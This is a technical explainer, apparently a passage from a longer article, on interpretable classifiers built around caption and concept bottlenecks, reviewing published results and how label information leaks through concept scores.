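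When Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced the descriptions with random words in the BLIP version that also had the image, accuracy on birds fell from 81.0 to 44.4 percent, so the classifier did use the text. But with meaningless text, it could only have reached 44.4 percent across 200 species by using the image.

On ImageNet, switching to LLaVA brought the text-only version within a point of the version that also used the image. Yamaguchi and Nishida conclude that the switch resolves the performance gap. That is fair for ImageNet, but the text-only version was still 7.2 points behind on cars and 13.4 points behind on aircraft, where telling two car or aircraft models apart may depend on a detail that the description leaves out.

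A small gap between the two versions also does not show that the version with the image relies on its text, because the two are trained separately.

Nothing in the training prevents the LLaVA describer from writing the class name. If it names an aircraft model, a text classifier has little left to do. The text is still a bottleneck, but it explains very little, because a reader learns which aircraft the describer recognised but not what the recognition was based on.

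### Captions with the names removed

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) close the direct path and also remove the names. Their describer is a frozen multimodal model, which accepts both images and text and is not trained on the labels. Their predictor is a separate text classifier.

Ordinary captions can be a poor basis for classification. *TextTeacher* (2026) reports an experiment with captions from a model called CoCa. A text encoder turned the captions into numbers, and a single layer learned to predict image labels from them. The predictions were right only about 52 to 53 percent of the time, which the paper attributes to captions lacking the detail that accurate recognition needs. Adapting the text encoder to the task might have extracted more information, but it could not have recovered details that the captions left out.

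Cagliyan and colleagues therefore ask for details explicitly. For each dataset, they give a language model a description of the subject and of how similar the classes are, and the model drafts a checklist of features such as colour, shape, texture, parts and their arrangement. They use the resulting prompt for every image in the dataset, to instruct the describer to report what it can see and discourage it from naming the object.

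For most datasets, the describer is a version of Qwen3-VL with about two billion parameters. It writes five captions for each image, choosing words more randomly each time. The less random captions tend to be plain and typical, and the others more varied, so a detail that one caption omits may appear in another. For ImageNet, which has far more images, the team used an eight-billion-parameter version and three captions per image.

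The describer sometimes names the object despite the prompt, so a simple program searches every caption for class names and broader group names and replaces them with a general phrase such as "the object". In the giraffe example, it would remove "giraffe" and keep the descriptions of the long neck and the patches. Censored captions may still contain leakage.

The text classifier is RoBERTa, a language model that the team fine-tuned to predict an image's label from a single caption. At test time, it scores every class separately for each caption. The system averages these scores across the captions and picks the class with the highest average. Unlike in a vote count, one caption that gives a class a high score can outweigh several that slightly favor another class. Because every caption contributes to the prediction, seeing all the text behind it requires reading all the captions.

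The team tested the system on six datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures from 10 and 100 everyday classes, and the others cover 200 bird species, 101 dishes, 102 kinds of flower and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The table compares its accuracy with that of two systems that predict from concept scores, PS-CBM and HybridCBM. PS-CBM had the best results of the systems that the paper lists as using convolutional networks, an older kind of image network. HybridCBM uses a vision transformer, a newer and usually stronger kind.

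| Dataset | Caption Bottleneck Model | PS-CBM | HybridCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4 | 89.8 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1 | 72.1 | 86.2 |
| Birds | 76.9 | 70.1 | 84.3 |
| Food | 93.7 | 83.0 | 92.6 |
| Flowers | 84.2 | 97.9 | 99.2 |
| ImageNet | 73.9 | 74.0 | 83.7 |

The captions did best on food, where they beat both concept systems. They fell between the two systems on birds and did worst on flowers, where they were 15 points behind HybridCBM. Cagliyan and colleagues warn that such comparisons are limited because the systems use different image networks and concepts, and they do not claim to have the strongest image classifier.

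Their comparison contains no ordinary image classifier. For two of the datasets, the BLIP-based classifier in *Explanation Bottleneck Models* is a rough substitute. It scored 83.5 percent on birds, 6.6 points above the censored captions, and 65.2 percent on ImageNet, 8.7 points below them. The eight-billion-parameter describer is much larger than the BLIP image encoder and learned from different data, so the ImageNet result does not mean that turning a photograph into text improves recognition.

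The comparison also omits the closest competing method, the LLaVA version of Explanation Bottleneck Models with a text-only classifier. Cagliyan and colleagues list only the BLIP version, which uses the image and scored 81.0 percent on birds and 67.8 percent on ImageNet. The LLaVA version scored 82.3 and 73.7 percent, so it was more accurate than the censored captions on birds and about equal on ImageNet, though its describer had learned from the labels and could name the class.

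Cagliyan and colleagues also try to show which parts of the captions matter. They delete a phrase, measure how far the score for the correct class falls, and group similar phrases into a ranked list for each class. They used GPT-3.5 to check whether the phrases for each bird species applied to it, and 92 percent passed. But the lists come only from training images that the system classified correctly, so they describe what usually supports a class and may not include the phrase that led to a particular mistake.

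### What each design gives up

The 2018 system lost 5.1 points of mean average precision by giving its classifier only text. It also needed a large collection of human-written captions and dialogues, which limits where the method can be used. Later describers were trained on other data before being used for the task, so builders no longer need such a collection.

Explanation Bottleneck Models trains the describer on the task. When LLaVA 1.5 was the describer and the classifier saw only its text, training the describer through the labels raised accuracy over a frozen describer by 2.7 points on cars and 7.4 points on ImageNet. This training again weakens the protection against a describer that chooses the label before writing the text. Versions that also use the image to classify are more accurate still, but the text in them is no longer a bottleneck.

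Caption Bottleneck Models do not train the describer, so it cannot learn from its mistakes that the edge of a petal separates two kinds of flower. It will mention the edge reliably only if the prompt asks for it. This may have contributed to the poor result on flowers, although no experiment isolated the cause. Another limit, which Cagliyan and colleagues acknowledge, is that their method cannot explain an existing classifier. A hospital that already uses an image classifier would have to replace it with the caption system, which could change the accuracy, before its staff could read what the predictions were based on.

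## How do bottlenecks made of named concepts work?

In 2019, Losch and colleagues kept most of a working image network and inserted a layer of named concepts partway through it. The network, PSPNet, labels every pixel of a street photograph as one of 19 classes, such as road, building, person or car. They built the bottleneck in three steps:

1. They took the trained network and chose a point at which to cut it.
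2. At that point they trained a detector for each of a set of parts and materials. Each detector computes a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. The training images came from another collection, Broden+, in which people had marked parts and materials pixel by pixel.
3. They put the detectors' scores in place of the internal numbers and retrained only the later layers on street photographs.

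The detectors stayed fixed during the last step, so the street labels could not change what the detectors scored. The team also avoided concepts as general as the classes, because a detector for whole cars, for example, would only have moved the labelling to an earlier layer, much as a caption that names the object does.

### What the concept layer cost

Losch and colleagues used two measures, pixel accuracy and mean intersection-over-union. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that get the right label. A network can do well on it while missing most bicycles, because bicycles cover few pixels. Mean intersection-over-union averages a score for each class, so every class has equal weight. A class's score is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotators assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them does. If 100 pixels show a bicycle and the network labels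 80 pixels as bicycle, 60 of them correctly, the score for bicycles is 60/120, or 50 percent.

The table gives the results with 70 concepts at different points in the network, from early to late.

| Network | Pixel accuracy | Mean intersection-over-union |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.2 | 78.5 |
| Original, trained for longer | 95.6 | 76.2 |
| Concepts at block 1 | 95.5 | 74.4 |
| Concepts at block 2 | 95.5 | 74.7 |
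| Concepts at block 3 | 95.1 | 73.1 |
| Concepts at block 4 | 95.5 | 76.2 |
| Concepts at the pyramid layer | 94.7 | 72.8 |
| Concepts at the second-to-last layer | 94.3 | 65.1 |

Adding the concept layer at block 4 barely lowered the network's intersection-over-union compared with a control. The score was 2.3 points below the original network's, but the original lost the same amount when the team trained it for 10,000 more steps without any concepts. They attribute the drop to the training, which rewards pixel accuracy, and pixel accuracy rose slightly.

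However, that position leaves a good deal of opaque computation between the concepts and the label. Very little remains at the second-to-last layer, but the network was least accurate with the concepts there, scoring 11.1 points below the control.

Shortening the list of concepts did little harm at first. With all 377 concepts at the pyramid layer, intersection-over-union was 76.4. It fell to 76.0 with 162 concepts, 72.8 with 70, 65.1 with 36 and 26.0 with 6. With 6 concepts, the network still labelled 82.1 percent of pixels correctly, compared with 95.7 percent with all 377.

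Losch and colleagues also tested concepts unrelated to streets. Short lists of relevant concepts worked better than short lists of irrelevant ones, but the difference was negligible with 86 or more concepts. A long enough list can therefore support correct labels regardless of what its concept names mean, which is an early sign of leakage in concept scores.

### Two functions and three ways to train them

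Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this kind of system its name and its usual definition. The prediction for an input x is

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here g is the describer, which scores k concepts, and f is the predictor. Each training example has an input x, its true concept values c and its true label y. Builders can give almost any network this form by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and penalising wrong concept scores.

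Let L_C be the penalty for wrong concepts, added up over the list, and L_Y the penalty for a wrong label. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, each of which minimises a total over the training examples:

- Independent training fits g by minimising L_C(g(x), c) and f by minimising L_Y(f(c), y). The predictor learns from the true concepts, although in use it receives the describer's scores.
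- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y). The predictor can adapt to the describer's mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c). The labels can now change the concept scores, and a smaller λ lets them do so more freely.

One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using 10 features that radiologists had scored, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes. The table shows the X-ray results as root-mean-square error, which counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones, and the bird results as the percentage of wrong answers.

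| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

The standard network has no concept layer, so the team measured its concept errors by training simple linear models to predict the concepts from its activations.

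On X-rays, the bottleneck cost nothing, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple linear case that suggests why. As the training set grows, the bottleneck's avoidable error divided by the standard model's is at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here d is the number of input values, and σ_Y² and σ_C² measure the noise in the labels and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the limit is 0.1, a tenfold reduction. The benefit disappears when the concepts are much noisier than the labels.

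On bird photographs, the independently trained model made 6.5 more errors per 100 photographs than the standard network, and the jointly trained model made 2.4 more. The jointly trained model also had a slightly lower concept error, which may explain its advantage over the independently trained one. Another possible explanation is that its concept scores carried extra information about the species.

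The low concept error on birds also needs careful interpretation. Because the original annotations were noisy, the team gave every bird of a species the attributes that most of its photographs had. A describer trained on these labels learns to report a species' usual wing colour even when the wing is out of sight, so the concept scores partly describe the species instead of the photograph.

Sharing concepts between species can still make a describer rely less on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and switched the backgrounds for testing. The standard network was wrong 62.7 percent of the time and the joint bottleneck 48.2 percent. A concept such as black wings had appeared against many backgrounds in training, so the background predicted the concept less reliably than it predicted the species. But an error rate of 48.2 percent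 means the describer still depended heavily on the background.

### Concept lists written by a language model

Radiologists had already scored the X-ray features, but most datasets lack concept labels, so researchers began asking language models to list concepts. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes an image method in which a language model writes the concepts and CLIP scores how well each one fits an image.

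In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to text. To classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class and got phrases such as "Overpriced" and "Generous portion sizes". The lists for their four datasets had 208 to 476 concepts each.

Asking a language model whether each concept applied to each text would have taken about 267 million queries in the largest case, which had 560,000 encyclopedia entries and 476 concepts. Sun and colleagues instead used a small model that turns texts into numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They scored each concept for each text by how close the concept's numbers were to the text's. They then trained a language model with a concept layer to reproduce the scores, and trained a linear layer to predict the label from them.

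Before training the concept layer, they applied "automatic concept correction", which sets a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT proposed the concept for a class other than the text's true label. The table shows the percentage of test texts classified correctly, with RoBERTa as the underlying language model.

| Model | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
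| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| Bottleneck without correction | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Bottleneck with correction | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |

The correction closed nearly all of the gap, but it can make concept scores wrong. Suppose a negative review complains about the prices but says the portions were generous. If ChatGPT listed generous portions as a concept for positive reviews, the procedure sets that score to zero because the review is negative, even though the text mentions them. The layer then learns partly whether a review mentions generous portions and partly whether it is positive. Some of the added accuracy may therefore come from class labels encoded in the concept scores.

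Sun and colleagues also asked people to rate how well the texts that most strongly activated a concept matched its name. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a system in which a language model had labelled the concepts. On film reviews, the two systems tied at 3.47. One of the texts that most strongly activated "Clever and unexpected humor" complained about a film that treats knees in the crotch as funny.

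Lists of this kind can also fit the task badly. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) points out that they are usually written without reference to the training images or the image network, so a list may miss differences that matter or include ones the network can barely detect. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds that language models can hallucinate concepts, and that earlier methods did not reliably measure how uncertain each concept was.

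### Concepts taken from the trained network

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found examples of the problem in concepts that a language model wrote for photographs of skin lesions. One was "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show. They instead look for concepts that a trained image network has already learned. MIT News covered this approach in March 2026 in *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*.

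They search for these with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the image network's internal numbers from a layer in which only a few units are active at a time. For one image, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|h|

where a is the original set of numbers, â is the rebuilt set, and h holds the activations of the units. The squared term rewards accurate rebuilding. The sum penalises activity, which pushes each unit towards responding to one recognisable thing.

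GPT-4.1 then names each unit, based on ten images that strongly activate the unit, with the important regions highlighted, and ten that do not. It must not use the name of a class. The earlier *Discover-then-Name* (2024) made a bottleneck directly from such units in CLIP. De Santis and colleagues do not use the units directly, because a name is only a guess about what a unit responds to. They have GPT-4.1 mark each named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and train a new concept layer on those annotations. A linear layer predicts the label from the concept layer's scores.

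One method keeps explanations short by limiting how many concepts matter to a prediction. Suppose a linear layer gives "giraffe" a weight of 3 for a long neck, 2 for patches, 0 for hooves and −4 for stripes. If the concept scores are 0.97, 0.91, 0.60 and 0.03, multiplying each weight by its score gives contributions of 2.91, 1.82, 0 and −0.12. Ignoring signs, these add up to 4.85. The neck and the patches account for 4.73 of that, more than 95 percent, so this prediction has two contributing concepts. The linear layer was adjusted until predictions had an average of five contributing concepts.

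The method uses five concepts per prediction on average, and the remaining concepts can still supply up to 5 percent of the total. This limit is looser than the one MIT News describes, which allows only five concepts per prediction. In the finished model for birds, 271 concepts kept some weight.

The table gives accuracy at this setting. The last two rows are earlier methods that use concepts written by a language model. De Santis and colleagues modified VLG-CBM to check every concept on images of every class.

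| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| Concepts from the network | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1 | 64.6 | Too costly to run |
| LF-CBM | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |

Taking concepts from the network produced the best bottleneck on all three datasets, but it still scored 3.0 to 6.6 points below the original network. Like Caption Bottleneck Models, the method produces a new classifier, so its explanations may not hold for the original network.

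### Concept lists and free text

A fixed list of concepts guarantees that every input gets a score for each one, whereas a caption may mention a giraffe's neck for one photograph and omit it for the next. But a model confined to predefined concepts cannot discover new ones, as Kulkarni (2026) points out in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. Extracting concepts from a trained network widens the choice to whatever that network has learned, but the list can become very long, as it did for ImageNet, where it had 2,648 entries.

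Lists of concepts are easier to check in bulk than captions. Given a set of trusted labels, a program can count how often each concept detector is wrong, whereas every caption makes different claims. But trusted labels are hard to get. When De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's marks on bird attributes with those of human annotators, the marks matched 69 percent of the time when GPT-4.1 was given 25 images at once and 74 percent when it was given one. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human labels. For a single prediction, free text may be easier to judge, because anyone can see whether "the animal has a long neck" is true of a photograph, while it's not obvious what would make a score of 0.97 wrong.

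The clearest advantage of a list of concepts is that the step from the concepts to the label can be linear. A reader can then do the giraffe sum by hand and see that the neck contributed most. Bucher and colleagues' text encoder doesn't allow this, and some concept models don't either. Koh and colleagues used a linear predictor for birds but a three-layer network for X-rays. Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, criticised the street-scene network because the layers after its concepts are highly non-linear and therefore hard to study.

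They also saw a weakness in linear predictors, which give a concept the same weight whatever else is in the image, even though a road may spoil one landscape and suit another. Their model, which rates the beauty of landscapes, first combines concepts into small groups. A group's score is a weighted geometric mean of its concepts' scores, so it is high only when all of them are present. With equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. On photographs from Flickr, the model did about as well as an ordinary network, and a reader could still see which groups raised or lowered the rating.

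*Chat-CBM* (2025) instead uses a language model to choose the label from concepts written as text. Users can discuss and amend the concepts in words, but the label no longer comes from a sum they can check.

When the list lacks a concept that the task needs, a strict bottleneck has no good way to make up for it. Suppose the task is to tell two kinds of giraffe apart by the outline of their patches. Scores for neck, patches, hooves and stripes should be the same for both kinds, so the predictor can only guess, unless the scores also encode the outline, which their names don't indicate. A caption could still describe the patches as jagged. If it doesn't, a reader may not notice the omission, whereas anyone who knows giraffes could see that the list lacks outline before the system is used.

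Builders often want to make up for an incomplete concept list by adding a direct path from the input to the prediction. Koh and colleagues suggest such a path, but warn that it may also carry information about the listed concepts, so that changing a concept's score no longer shows its full effect. Sun and colleagues needed one when they extended their method from classifying text to writing it, because no list of topics or sentiments is enough to choose the next word. They added a layer of unnamed units beside the concepts and trained it to prevent a classifier from recovering the listed concepts from those units. The unnamed units still influence every word, so the concepts in that version are no longer a bottleneck.

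## How can information get through without being read?

Naming one of 200 bird species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, enough to give every species its own code. The code doesn't need to have anything to do with the concepts' names, so the answers to "black wings?", "hooked beak?" and six more questions could be a species number in binary.

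A code like this could go unnoticed in a model whose concepts look accurate. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks for birds had 112 concepts and got 3.1 to 3.4 percent of the values wrong. Suppose a describer scored 104 concepts perfectly and used the other eight as an arbitrary code. The code would agree with the true values about half the time by chance, so about four of the 112 values, or 3.6 percent, would be wrong. A low error rate therefore can't rule out such a code, though this isn't evidence that Koh and colleagues' models used one.

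Probabilities can carry more unread information than yes-or-no answers. A score with three decimal places has about 500 values on each side of 0.5. If a reader counts anything above 0.5 as "present", one score could identify the species and still fall on the correct side of 0.5 for its concept every time. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 30,000 can carry up to 14.9 bits, nearly twice what it takes to identify a species.

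A narrow bottleneck therefore limits how much information reaches the predictor, but it doesn't ensure that the concept names describe that information.

### Do concept scores depend on the right part of the image?

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, checked whether scores for concepts such as leg colour depend on the matching part of the bird. They used saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects an output. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and none of the three saliency methods they tried linked the score for leg colour to the legs. Joint and independent training gave similar maps.

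They suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept layers, so the maps are weak evidence. The labels could also explain the result. They give every bird of a species the same leg colour, so a describer can get the colour right without looking at the legs. Independent training wouldn't fix this because it uses the same labels.

In an experiment on knee X-rays that does not rely on saliency maps, they trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a predictor given the radiologists' true value for that concept. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the arthritis grade, so lower is better.

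| What the predictor receives | Best single concept | Worst single concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from joint training | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Scores from sequential training | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores from independent training | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, the model's score for one concept predicted the arthritis grade almost as well as its scores for ten, and far better than the true value of any single concept. The score must have contained information about the grade that the concept itself does not. The other two training schemes gave results close to those for the true values.

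### Why do the scores carry more than the concept?

Joint training rewards a describer for putting label information into its scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can happen without that reward. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a describer on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They then trained a separate predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores.

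The true answer to both questions was always "no", so a predictor using the true answers would be right half the time, while the predictor that used the scores was right 69 percent of the time. A score reflects how far an image lies from the describer's boundary between fours and other digits. A slanted nine looks more like a four than a round zero does, and the predictor can learn from such differences even though the describer never saw an odd-or-even label.

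Someone inspecting this predictor would find that it relied on "is a four" and might conclude that fours matter to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues warn of the same mistake in medicine. If a model's score for increased tremors predicts Parkinson's disease well, it doesn't follow that tremors and the disease occur together in the data.

Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another experiment from the same paper, three numbers were each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the model had to predict whether at least two were positive. The concept list covered the signs of only two. When those two signs match, they determine the answer. Otherwise the predictor has to guess, so the best possible accuracy from the true concepts is 75 percent. Jointly trained models exceeded 90 percent when the penalty for wrong concepts was small enough, because the scores for the two listed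 signs also carried information about the third.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so the true values of those concepts can't separate them. But a describer could score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and a predictor could label the animal by comparing the two scores.

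The effect was measured on 200 bird species. "Soft" models pass probabilities to the predictor, and "hard" models pass only yes-or-no values. A smaller λ gives the concepts less weight during joint training.

| Model | All concepts right (%) | Species right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
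| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, with linked concepts | 81.4 | 81.7 |

At λ = 0.01, the model got every concept right for only one photograph in a thousand but still named 82.1 percent of the species correctly. A single mistake among the 112 concepts counts as a failure, so even a model that got 94 percent of individual concepts right would get a perfect list only about once in a thousand photographs if its mistakes were independent. But reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 made perfect lists much rarer and barely changed the accuracy on species, so the predictor can't have been relying on the concepts as a reader would understand them.

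### How can irrelevant concepts work as well as relevant ones?

In Losch and colleagues' street-scene network, irrelevant concepts did about as well as relevant ones once the list reached 86 concepts. Losch and colleagues suggest that a list that long contained more concepts than the task needed.

The comparison is rough. Only 70 of the 377 concepts were classed as relevant, so the longest relevant list probably included some borderline choices. A model can also score well on pixel accuracy despite significant errors.

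Mahinpei and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using meaningless concepts. They drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and treated which side of each boundary an image fell on as a concept. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using only zeros, ones, sixes and sevens.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values (%) | Accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
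| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 50 | 78.2 | 89.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A network given the pixels directly reached 99 percent accuracy. With 100 meaningless concepts, predictions from the concept scores came within seven points of that, and even predictions from the yes-or-no values were right far more often than guessing would be.

A predictor can recover information from detectors that have no meaning. Suppose an image network describes a picture with two numbers, a and b, and two meaningless detectors compute a + b and a − b. The predictor can recover both numbers, because half the sum of the detectors' scores is a and half the difference is b. More generally, *Concept Flow Models* (2026) states that if straight boundaries can separate the classes using d numbers per image, random concepts will probably preserve the separation once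 the number of concepts reaches a constant multiple of d.

The layers where Losch and colleagues inserted their concepts had between 128 and 4,096 numbers, so 86 detectors could not have preserved all the information. Fewer detectors can be enough if the images vary mainly in a few ways, as Mahinpei and colleagues think handwritten digits do. *Concept Flow Models* proposes splitting the classification into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. If the tree has m decision points, it would take about m times as many random concepts to do the same job.

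### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure compares accuracies. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

By this measure, the odd-or-even predictor leaked 69 − 50 = 19 points. But a result of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because a model can gain accuracy from leaked information and lose the same amount through ordinary mistakes. With real data, the best possible accuracy also has to be estimated.

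Other measures use mutual information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two kinds of leakage that earlier papers distinguished. Here Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is what the describer produces for it, and Y is the true label.

- Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), so that the score reveals more about the label than the concept does.
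- Inter-concept leakage occurs when I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), so that the score for one concept reveals more about another concept than its own true value does.

Checking scores one at a time can miss information spread across several. Suppose a describer nudges the scores for "fur" and "tail" in the same direction for cats and in opposite directions for dogs, choosing at random whether the "fur" score goes up or down. Only the two scores together would indicate the animal.

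A low leakage score may also mean that the predictor doesn't need the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based one, which scores how well labels and concepts fit together. The energy-based model's leakage is near zero because it predicts the label directly from the image, so little label information needs to pass through the concepts.

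### What do training and rounding prevent?

Margeloiu and colleagues recommend independent training, in which the predictor learns its rule from true concept values and so can't learn the describer's quirks. This supports the premise that a reader and the predictor interpret a concept the same way. In Havasi and colleagues' tests, however, the independently trained soft model identified the bird species correctly 72.8 percent of the time, against 82.7 percent for the best jointly trained one. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes such losses to the lack of communication between the two parts during training. Independent training also needs true concept labels, and it can't correct labels that describe the species instead of the photograph.

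An independently trained predictor still receives fractional scores during use. Rounding each score to yes or no lets the reader see the same values as the predictor. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the label. Predictors that received unrounded scores were highly accurate, while those that received rounded values fell to about 50 percent, as they should have. The paper also ran the describer several times with random parts switched off. Averaging the unrounded scores from these runs gave higher accuracy than averaging the rounded ones, which suggests that leakage had returned.

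Random yes-or-no values gave 78 percent accuracy, so rounding doesn't help with long lists of irrelevant concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives this as a reason to look for a different design.

Rounding usually lowers accuracy, and Havasi and colleagues try to recover the lost accuracy in two ways. One is to let the describer use its earlier answers, so that after answering that an animal has fur, it can rule out scales. The resulting model, listed as "linked concepts" in their table, was within a point of the best soft model on species and far better on concepts. The hard models also trained for longer and had a more complex predictor than the soft ones, so rounding and linking may not fully explain these results. Multiplying the reported time per training round by the number of rounds gives about 53 minutes for the soft bird models and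 4.6 hours for the linked one.

These hard models also average their predictions over 200 randomly drawn sets of yes-or-no values. Each set is easy to read, but the predicted label depends on all 200.

When the list lacks a concept that the task needs, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units. That opens a direct path, though their system can estimate the units from the concepts instead and so predict without it. They use the side channel to measure how complete a concept list is:

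C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is 1 if the input x adds no information about the label y once the concepts c are known, and 0 if the concepts provide no information about the label. A low value indicates that important concepts are missing.

Adding an unnamed unit to a jointly trained model does not keep other information out of the named concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this in the task with three signs, the unnamed unit did not reliably learn the missing sign, and it sometimes carried information about the other two. They also tested a method that makes concept representations uncorrelated, but information still leaked because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

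### A penalty for everything except the concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes leakage to how these models are trained. Training requires each score to contain enough information to recover its concept, but doesn't prevent the score from containing other information too. A score that encoded the entire photograph would meet the requirement as long as the concept could be recovered from it.

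The paper's Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models add the missing requirement, which is I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0. Here X is the input, zⱼ is the number the describer produces for concept j, and cⱼ is the concept's true value. To push the model towards this, training minimises

L = L_label + β L_concepts + γ Σⱼ D_KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

The first two terms penalise wrong labels and wrong concepts, as in ordinary joint training. In the last term, p(zⱼ | x) is the distribution of zⱼ given the input, and q(zⱼ | cⱼ) is its distribution given only the concept. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are and is zero when they match. Builders choose β and γ, and a larger γ makes the limit stricter.

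For a yes-or-no concept, the method sets a target of 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and penalizes the squared distance from the target. Suppose a giraffe on grass gets 3.4 for "long neck" and a giraffe in a zoo gets 2.6. Both have long necks, so the penalty pulls both numbers towards 3 and shrinks the difference that could have revealed the background. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number, which makes small remaining differences hard to use.

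To test the method, the team left some known features off the concept lists and trained other networks to recover them. Leakage in the table is the percentage of uncertainty about an unlisted feature that the describer's numbers remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal. In Shapes3D, the task is to name the shape of an object in a computer-generated scene.

| Model | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Birds leakage | Birds accuracy |
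|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 45.5 | 100.0 | 19.8 | 72.1 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 18.1 | 100.0 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Minimal, low γ | 2.5 | 100.0 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal, medium γ | 0.2 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 70.8 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0 | 30.1 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

The ordinary concept bottleneck model identified every shape correctly from concepts that contain almost no information about shape. When the penalty was strict, accuracy fell to about 30 percent, so nearly all of the original performance had come from leakage. The paper argues that this drop should not count against the method, since the concepts never justified the higher accuracy.

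The row for low γ shows how a leakage measure can mislead. Measured leakage on Shapes3D was only 2.5 percent, yet the model still named every shape. The team tested for unlisted features using only the colours of the floor and wall, so the measure did not cover shape.

Information leaked even when it was useless for the task. Scene orientation in Shapes3D has no bearing on the label, but the ordinary concept bottleneck model's numbers removed 20.6 percent of the uncertainty about the orientation. The penalty reduced this leakage to zero at every setting.

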